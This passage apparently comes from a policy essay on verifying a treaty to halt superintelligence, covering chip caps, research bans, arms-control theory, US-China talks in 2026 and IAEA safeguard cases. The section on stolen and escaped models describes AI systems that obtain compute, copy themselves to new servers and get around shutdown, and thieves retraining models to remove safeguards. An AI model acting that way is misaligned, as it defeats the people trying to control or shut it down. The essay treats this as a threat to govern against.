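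Each reduction in the chip limit affects more people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. A limit of sixteen chips affects companies and well-funded laboratories. A limit of one would also affect students and small businesses, and the next reduction would cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible by the time a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

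Hardware is also getting cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that FLOP per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so with g = 3 the cost of training a given model falls almost fourfold every year. The treaty would slow this by restricting chip research, but existing chips would still get cheaper as they age.

Lowering the limits would therefore keep them effective for a few more years at most if research continues at close to its recent pace. Officials would also have to notice in time that the limits need lowering. The draft assigns its technical staff to test permitted models for this purpose, but those tests would miss a method that a violator had kept secret.

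### Restricting the research

MIRI also proposes stopping the research itself. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think no long halt can work without it. Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

The first of their three reasons is the steady erosion described above, and the second is a sudden improvement in AI methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress in one step, and the later study's figure is far higher. A sudden advance might weaken the treaty without the warning that steady progress would give governments.

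The third is a new way of building AI that needs little compute. Nearly all of today's leading systems use deep learning, which trains large networks on huge amounts of data. Scher and colleagues mention several alternatives, including systems modelled on the brain and programs built from explicit logical rules, and concede that the treaty would not be robust if such a method succeeded. People learn from much less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible, but it doesn't suggest that anyone is close to finding them. If a violator had such a method, tracking chips and metering data centres would be nearly useless. Restrictions on research would be the only defence left, and Scher and colleagues say the work might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

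To enforce the restrictions, each government would set up an agency to tell researchers what is off limits, punish violations and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, with the interviewee's home government watching. They could also track where those people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Anyone training a model above 10²² FLOP would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be a sign of forbidden research.

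The plan depends on how few people have the necessary skills, and Scher and colleagues offer several counts:

- The people critical to the leading models probably number in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to build one.
- Top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.
- About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.
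- Tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Large states could easily watch 5,000 people, but watching 70,000 would be harder. Losing track of 1 per cent of them would mean missing 700 people, several times the number on Luan's list. The larger groups matter more over time, because students can learn from papers already published, and the next important idea may come from someone not on any list.

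Scher and colleagues suggest paying former AI researchers as well as monitoring them. Their precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A generous salary would probably do more than an annual interview to keep a talented engineer away from a secret project.

It would do little about a secret project run by the engineer's own government. Barnett points out that states may refuse inspectors access to classified research programmes whether or not they are breaking the treaty, so rivals can't tell from a refusal whether a state is cheating. Researchers could also move to countries that don't cooperate. A large project would have to recruit well-known people, and their disappearance from public work might attract attention, but a small project might not need them.

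Another objection is that the ban would restrict freedom. Foreign officials would question scientists about their ideas, and people could go to prison for publishing or teaching mathematics. The treaty's technical staff could also change which research is forbidden, subject to a veto by either government. Scientists may avoid research that could later be forbidden, so the ban would probably discourage some useful, legal work too. A government that already harasses academics would also have an excuse to keep files on them.

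The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite show how unsettled this is. A 1946 American law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violates free speech. The United States also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996, but this example fits MIRI's case poorly because strong encryption is now in every smartphone. A better example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists worried about new genetic techniques agreed not to do certain experiments, although they chose those limits themselves.

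Scher and colleagues reply that building superintelligence without a treaty carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could give a handful of people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. If they are right about the danger, some loss of academic freedom is worth accepting, but that doesn't mean the safeguards would work in a country without independent courts.

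### Models that can do research themselves

Everything so far assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before AI can automate AI research, because banning human researchers from a subject achieves much less if a permitted model can do the same work. In 2025 they cited independent forecasts that AI research would be automated between 2028 and 2033.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a formula that shows why this matters so much for a treaty. It counts the "effective researchers" that AI supplies as

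N = K × C^γ

where K is the amount of inference compute, C is the models' capability, and γ sets how much extra capability is worth. A cap on training holds down C. But the draft allows inference on any number of chips at monitored sites, so K could stay very large and keep growing. While models are too weak to do useful research, this makes no difference. Once they are good enough, a company could double its research workforce by doubling the number of chips it runs, without training anything.

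The draft's assumption may not hold for long. Barnett warned in August 2026 that AI companies are racing to automate AI research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues noted that major technology companies already credited AI with a substantial fraction of their code. They cite a CNBC report in which Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, put his company's share at as much as 30 per cent. These are the companies' own claims, and they concern code, which is only part of research. People may still be doing the hardest part, deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean, even if they write little of the code.

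Later evidence is mixed. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on its index of AI capabilities and led in mathematics, but did not lead in software engineering, the skill closest to the daily work of an AI laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published the same month, lists serious weaknesses in the data needed to predict a feedback loop. Its estimate of how much algorithmic progress improves a model assumes that the gains are equal at every scale, which the studies of small training runs contradict. If important ideas need large experiments, even a million automated researchers would have to wait for chips, and a cap on training would restrain them too.

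Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the opposite possibility, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that limits on hardware no longer matter. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth. But a treaty needs its assumption to hold with some margin, and that margin is now small. Scher and colleagues claimed only that their plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and warned that advances in capabilities or methods could weaken it. Governments that signed it in 2027 should expect to need controls on inference from the start.

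Barnett describes two kinds of control. Inspectors could check that chips run only approved models, or they could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, among the jobs a model is doing. Checking which models run is easier, and the tests for substituted models described earlier would help. Detecting forbidden work is very hard, because a request to speed up a piece of training code looks much like ordinary programming.

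### Stolen and escaped models

The formula at the start of this section gives the compute needed to train a model from scratch, but a thief who copies the weights needs only enough chips to run the model, no matter how strict the cap is or how slowly algorithms improve. For current models, the sixteen chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would probably be enough. With the same chips, the thief could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or use it to train a smaller model that runs on fewer chips.

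According to Barnett, governments couldn't undo such a theft by ordering everyone to delete the model. Developers train a large model as copies on many chips and save snapshots along the way, so many copies exist before anyone steals one. Even with tamper-proof records of the training, someone could recover the weights from physical signals the chips give off. The developer is best placed to do this, and could then give inspectors a convincing record that every copy had been deleted.

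A theft by one group is less serious than a public release. Police might recover the files from a few known people, although they couldn't be sure nobody had made another copy. After thousands of downloads, the regime could no longer control who had the model and would have to search for the clusters running it. A state that had signed the treaty in good faith might also decide it needed the model for its own defence.

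A model could also spread on its own. Researchers use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system's ability to obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and get around attempts to shut it down. Some systems with these abilities might be only a nuisance. If a catastrophically dangerous one escaped, inspectors would have to look for software that can move between machines, whose owners may not know it is there. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. He notes that even those might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

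## Would rival states accept the inspections?

A government can limit AI in its own country whenever it likes, but foreign inspectors can enter its data centres only with its consent. The United States and China would both have to give that consent and keep giving it. Each would want to see a lot of the other's computing while showing as little as possible of its own.

### Why arms control is rare

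Rival states that build weapons against each other often spend enormous sums and end up with roughly the same balance of power. They could agree to keep that balance and save the money, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that would help in a war. They argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, can't be the full answer, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

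Their model has two states, which can be called the builder and the watcher:

1. The builder could secretly develop a new weapon. The watcher could respond by attacking or by arming itself.
2. Both would be better off with a deal in which the builder stays unarmed and gets something in return.
3. The builder will keep the deal only if the watcher is likely enough to catch it cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
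4. Inspections make cheating easier to catch, but they may also show the watcher where the builder is weak. If they reveal too much, the watcher will do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. Avoiding this is the security requirement.
5. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

The third step can be written as an inequality, slightly simplified here by treating future gains as worth as much as present ones:

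[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the watcher can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the programme.

Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 50 (G = 50), the watcher needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the programme. If it is worth 80, the watcher needs at least a two-in-three chance. If any inspections that catch more than half of all cheating would also reveal too much to be safe, the two states could make a deal when G is 50 but not when it is 80.

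If inspections revealed nothing of military use, Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The paper's historical cases fit its model fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections so it could monitor Germany. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Iraq was protecting Saddam or hiding weapons, and this doubt contributed to the 2003 war.

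Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure covers all the spending in those races, not just the share that this one problem caused.

Under this model, a ban on superintelligence is particularly difficult. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a skilled nuclear state to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because the first few bombs change the balance of power most. If one superintelligence would be decisive, the gain from cheating (G) is enormous, and inspectors would have to catch nearly every attempt. The low compute cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues helps, because a violator would gain very little from a single training run just over it, but enforcing it requires inspecting more buildings.

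### What kind of technology is an AI chip?

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) and found that two features mattered for arms control. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

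| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few barriers to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". They judge how easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart by its physical form, how it is developed, how its owners deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. AI chips are hard to tell apart by any of these criteria. The same H100, made in the same factory and housed in the same kind of building, can run a hospital's software or a forbidden training job. Converting a data centre only requires running a different program,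 while converting a warship takes months in a shipyard. The treaty's task is even harder, because it must separate permitted computing from forbidden computing, and both may be civilian.

AI chips are spreading into more of the economy. One data centre might serve banks, drug companies and an intelligence agency, so an inspector looking for a training run could learn about their work. A government could move its secret work to separate buildings, but it would then have to let inspectors into those too or leave a gap in the inspections.

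This seems to put AI chips in the dead zone, but the question isn't settled. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places them somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, because a large cluster is a visible industrial site that depends on a few suppliers. Which view is right depends on what the treaty limits. Satellites can help check a limit on the size of data centres, as spies once counted warships, but checking a limit on what the chips compute requires someone to look inside.

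The two governments would also worry about different secrets. American companies have the stronger models, so they have more to lose if inspectors learn how those models are trained. Training secrets would still be valuable under the treaty, because they would help whichever country left it first. China's government reveals less about itself, and Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to find inspections riskier because inspectors have more to discover.

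### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven.

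Daley treats the two numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate, while every extra visit gave the other side another opportunity to spy. Neither number came from a calculation of how many visits would be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and one was a bomb. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. They could improve the odds by visiting the most suspicious sites first, but some doubt would remain with either number.

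The talks faced other obstacles besides the four visits a year, including how inspections would work. But the treaty the two countries signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only category that required on-site inspections. Both countries kept testing underground for decades.

Technical uncertainty also helped the ban's opponents. Setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity weakens the tremor, and nobody knew how easily a country could do this in practice. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the negotiations, writes that opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that got caught. Negotiators on AI would have to settle similar questions, such as how large a secret run inspectors must be able to detect and how quickly, and critics could always suggest another way to hide a run.

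An AI treaty could end in the same kind of compromise, limiting new giant data centres, which satellites can see, but not what existing ones compute. The 1963 treaty was still worth having because it stopped those countries from testing in the open air. The equivalent AI treaty would be much weaker, since the largest existing sites could exceed the draft's training limit within hours.

### Better analysis, more exposure

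AI could help inspectors by finding patterns in records that people would miss. Daley's main argument is that the same ability makes handing over the records more dangerous. Even a series of brief statements that a data centre has complied could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power use and hiring, and with satellite images, they might also show when the laboratory's next model is due. A government would have to consider what future AI systems could extract from data that its rival had stored for years.

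Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians at home then demand stricter proof, and this requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. The argument is plausible, but he does not estimate how strong the effect is.

Whether rival states would accept inspections also depends on where the data come from. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman separates information that a state can gather by itself from information its rival has to provide. Better analysis of satellite images makes agreements more likely, because the images would exist with or without a treaty. Better analysis of what inspectors bring home makes agreements less likely if it reveals more than the treaty requires. For AI, information that states gather themselves would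 help most with finding data centres, while information that rivals provide would be a problem mainly for inspections inside them.

The best reply to Daley is that inspectors may not need to see the data. Vaynman uses "demonstrable control" to describe equipment that collects only what the two sides agreed on and lets the inspected side confirm this. Nuclear researchers have worked on ways to confirm that two objects match without revealing the design of either. The confidential devices described earlier are meant to do something similar for computing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a perfect device of this kind would raise the chance of detection without helping an attacker, which would remove the conflict.

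Real devices would fall short of that. To convince the inspected state that a device isn't spying, its makers may have to explain exactly how it works, which could help a state cheat. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole regime could do the same against a hostile government. No device can control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources. A complete list of data centres would also give an adversary a list of targets. This matters more for military sites than for commercial ones, which are hard to hide anyway.

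Nuclear arms control currently gives little reason to expect rival states to accept intrusive inspections. New START, the last treaty that let the United States and Russia check each other's long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes relying on satellites and other remote sensing because Russia opposes intrusive visits. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, concludes that AI rules modelled on arms control are most feasible with less intrusive checks. A strict cap on AI training would need more intrusive ones.

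### Why a leader might refuse

Even good inspections can't give a country a reason to sign the treaty. Daley points out that a country far enough ahead may expect superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage, and even having to announce large training runs would weaken that advantage. A country that is behind has more to gain from slowing everyone down.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how fear of a shared disaster could persuade the leader to accept a treaty. A country scores 100 points if it wins the race to a controlled superintelligence, −50 if its rival wins, and 0 if a treaty keeps things as they are. The race could also end in a disaster for everyone. The table gives the risk of disaster above which the treaty becomes the better choice.

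| Chance of winning if there is no disaster | Disaster counts as −1,000 | Disaster counts as −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 30% | Any risk | Any risk |

A leader confident of winning the race must see a much higher risk of disaster before it will sign than a country with even odds. The perceived severity of the disaster matters even more, and a government that counts extinction as ten times worse will sign at about a tenth of the risk. If the leader values the treaty at −30 because its rival may cheat, the risk at which it will sign rises from the 7.8 per cent in the top row to 10.6 per cent.

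Both rivals can also believe they will win. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. If each gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning, at least one is overconfident, and neither will sign the treaty until it puts the risk above 5.2 per cent.

The estimates cited earlier put Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" on chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He calls keeping the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An official who expects that lead to last has little reason to give it up. A sceptical essay from NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that China benefits if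 it can slow everyone else while speeding up itself. That is a good reason to demand inspections, but not to refuse a treaty if the race might kill both sides.

Fear of AI has already moved both governments a little toward talks. The Trump administration had shown little interest in them until Anthropic released Mythos, a powerful model that alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). CISS, a security research centre at China's Tsinghua University, warns that either country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and that AI may help small groups make biological weapons. These dangers threaten both countries, whichever is ahead in AI. But governments can reduce them with a hotline and better safeguards at home, so the dangers don't lead directly to a cap on training.

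### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American government, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

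Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In Washington that September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", while China's State Council calls it AI. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

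Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also called for care, VOA reports. A treaty with international inspectors is close to what both men say they reject.

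After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or just approved it.

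China's public position sounds closer to the treaty's aim. At the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The published account of his remarks includes neither limits on development nor an offer to admit inspectors. Three days earlier, Washington announced its new restrictions on renting advanced chips abroad, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Those rules could make a register of chips more useful to American officials, but they give Beijing reason to see chip tracking as a weapon against it.

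Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, said in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Congress could pass such a ban without China's consent, but the ban would restrain only companies under American law.

Positions like these can change. Vaynman argues in her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, sometimes makes arms control possible, according to the New Books Network's summary. A change of leader can also end cooperation, as it did with the Geneva channel. Trump told Fox News that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (2026). Tariffs appear to be the main business left over for their meeting there.

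## What do nuclear safeguards achieve, and where does the comparison fail?

Nuclear technology is the main technology with both civilian and military uses that governments let foreign inspectors examine closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites since the 1960s. Its safeguards are checks meant to catch any state that diverts nuclear material to weapons. People who want an AI treaty often ask for an "IAEA for AI", and the IAEA's record gives some idea of what they could expect.

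Most safeguards rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

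### How inspectors check a country

Each state begins by declaring how much nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how its nuclear plants are laid out. Inspectors then check the figures much as an auditor checks a warehouse, by calculating

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

The difference between the plutonium a plant records and the plutonium inspectors measure should be zero, but no measurement is exact. A large plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If its measurements were off by 1 per cent, 80 kg could go missing undetected, enough for about ten bombs. Accounting for chip-hours at large data centres has the same problem.

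Inspectors therefore add seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it. As long as both keep working, inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" and don't need to measure the contents again. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a cheat might try to get around these checks, including false records, dummy fuel rods and material borrowed from another plant while the inspectors are in the building. Smugglers of AI servers have reportedly used dummies too.

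Environmental sampling is harder to evade. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth and send the dust to laboratories, which can identify microscopic particles of uranium and tell whether they are enriched. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Even a thorough cleaning may leave particles behind.

Under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that the agency introduced in 1997, a state also reports on activities such as mining uranium and making enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material.

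About once a year, IAEA analysts in Vienna review all the information they have on each state. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The analysts look for contradictions between the streams. They also identify each technically plausible way the state could obtain enough material for one bomb, then plan inspections to monitor the steps involved.

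If the agency finds a problem, its head reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish the state itself, but the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure, and they are the same five states the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

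### How much material, and how fast

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The table combines the glossary's quantities and conversion times with the agency's usual timeliness goals for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Detection goal |
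|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time for detection should roughly match the time for conversion, but it doesn't for the most dangerous material. A well-prepared state could take highly enriched uranium the day after an inspection and finish the metal parts before the next one.

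In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and covered over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility, which would be far too few to monitor a data centre that could break a training ban in seven hours. An AI regime would need equipment that works without inspectors present.

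Nuclear safeguards are cheap, though. In the early 2020s, they accounted for roughly €150 million a year of the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget, a little more than the price of 5,000 H100 chips.

The agency reached conclusions on 179 states for 2025, some much stronger than others. Sada El-Balad, an Egyptian news site, reports that 75 states received the strongest conclusion, which is that the agency found no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity. For 63 more, analysts were still assessing whether there was undeclared activity, and for another 32 the conclusion covered only declared material.

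Nuclear-armed states face much lighter safeguards. The five in the NPT choose which facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so inspectors there check only the items each has agreed to put under safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes both arrangements.

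### Iraq: inspectors who saw only what they were shown

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted safeguards. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors visited the declared reactors at its Tuwaitha research centre and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a crash project to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel in the roughly six months between inspections.

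The 1991 Gulf War interrupted both efforts. Outsiders learned the size of Iraq's secret programme only after the war, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

This failure to detect came mostly from the rules. Inspectors checked that Iraq's declarations were correct, but had little means of checking that they were complete. The agency started a reform programme in 1993 to fix this, which led to the Additional Protocol. An AI regime that inspected only declared data centres would repeat the original mistake, however good its meters were.

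### North Korea: caught early, armed anyway

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single round. Laboratory analysis of samples showed several rounds, so it had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. When inspectors asked to examine two suspected waste sites in early 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

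The Board reported the case to the Security Council within weeks. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years, then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

The NPT allows a member to leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. A state can therefore learn a good deal as a member and leave before it builds a weapon. Governments still dispute whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, but the dispute has made no practical difference. In April 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi reported "a rapid increase" in activity at North Korean nuclear facilities (Newsday, 2026). South Korea's unification minister had said in September 2025 that four North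 Korean enrichment plants were running every day.

Inspectors found evidence of cheating within about a year of arriving, and governments then had 13 years before the first test. They used the time to negotiate, with some success, but never agreed on anything that would stop the programme for good.

### Iran: when action destroyed the evidence

Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors visited three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. Inspectors had the right to go there because Iran was then provisionally applying the Additional Protocol. In 2021, Iran stopped applying it and stopped giving early notice of new nuclear plants.

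The agency spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025, its Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

Until then, inspectors had known Iran's declared stockpile in detail. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that the stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of which inspectors had verified. That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran had already done most of the enrichment work needed for a standard weapon and would have to enrich the uranium only a little further.

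After the attacks, inspectors could no longer say where any of this uranium was. Seven of the damaged facilities had contained declared nuclear material. On 12 June, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the attacks began before inspectors could visit it. As of November 2025, the agency did not know the plant's precise location.

Access recovered slightly, then got worse. In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed on steps to restart inspections, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn. Around the same time, France, Germany and Britain were using a provision of the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions, according to UN News (2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since worked only at the Bushehr power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports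 that the war also damaged nuclear facilities, though The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) describes no major strikes on them since 2025.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the non-compliance finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any penalty. The previous referral, in 2006, led to several rounds of sanctions. In late October, the Council voted 11 to 2 to put the matter on its agenda, a procedural vote that no member can veto, and Grossi asked for immediate access.

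He still did not have it in November, when the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. This doesn't mean that Iran has diverted any, since some of the uranium may be buried under the damaged buildings.

Iran's explanation for resisting inspections is close to Coe and Vaynman's theory of why states refuse them. Its ambassador in Vienna argued that inspectors' findings could help plan the next attack, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* in Al-Ahed News, a partisan outlet sympathetic to Tehran. Iran, Russia and China jointly say that full inspections depend on an end to attacks and credible guarantees against new ones, according to *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* in Israel National News. The United States and three European governments reply that Iran has no right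 to suspend its obligations and no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran may be breaking its agreement, and inspectors' reports may also be useful to people choosing targets.

Inspectors knew about Iran's violations, unlike Iraq's secret programme, and Iran faced military action before it had a bomb, unlike North Korea. The strikes may well have delayed an Iranian bomb by destroying equipment, but they also ended the monitoring of enough uranium for about ten bombs. An AI regime that relied on attacking data centres could face the same trade-off, and a copied model would be much easier to move than uranium.

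### The plan to own the dangerous plants

Before the IAEA existed, some American officials and scientists doubted that inspection could work. In March 1946, a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, head of a public power company, published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspectors alone could not keep nations from making bombs if those nations ran their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors.

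The argument was that inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Each nation would suspect the others of preparing to convert their plants, which would give it a reason to prepare too. Checking every stage of a growing industry would take a great many inspectors, and their constant questioning would cause friction. Talented scientists also wouldn't want to spend their careers policing others, so inspectors would fall behind the people they were watching.

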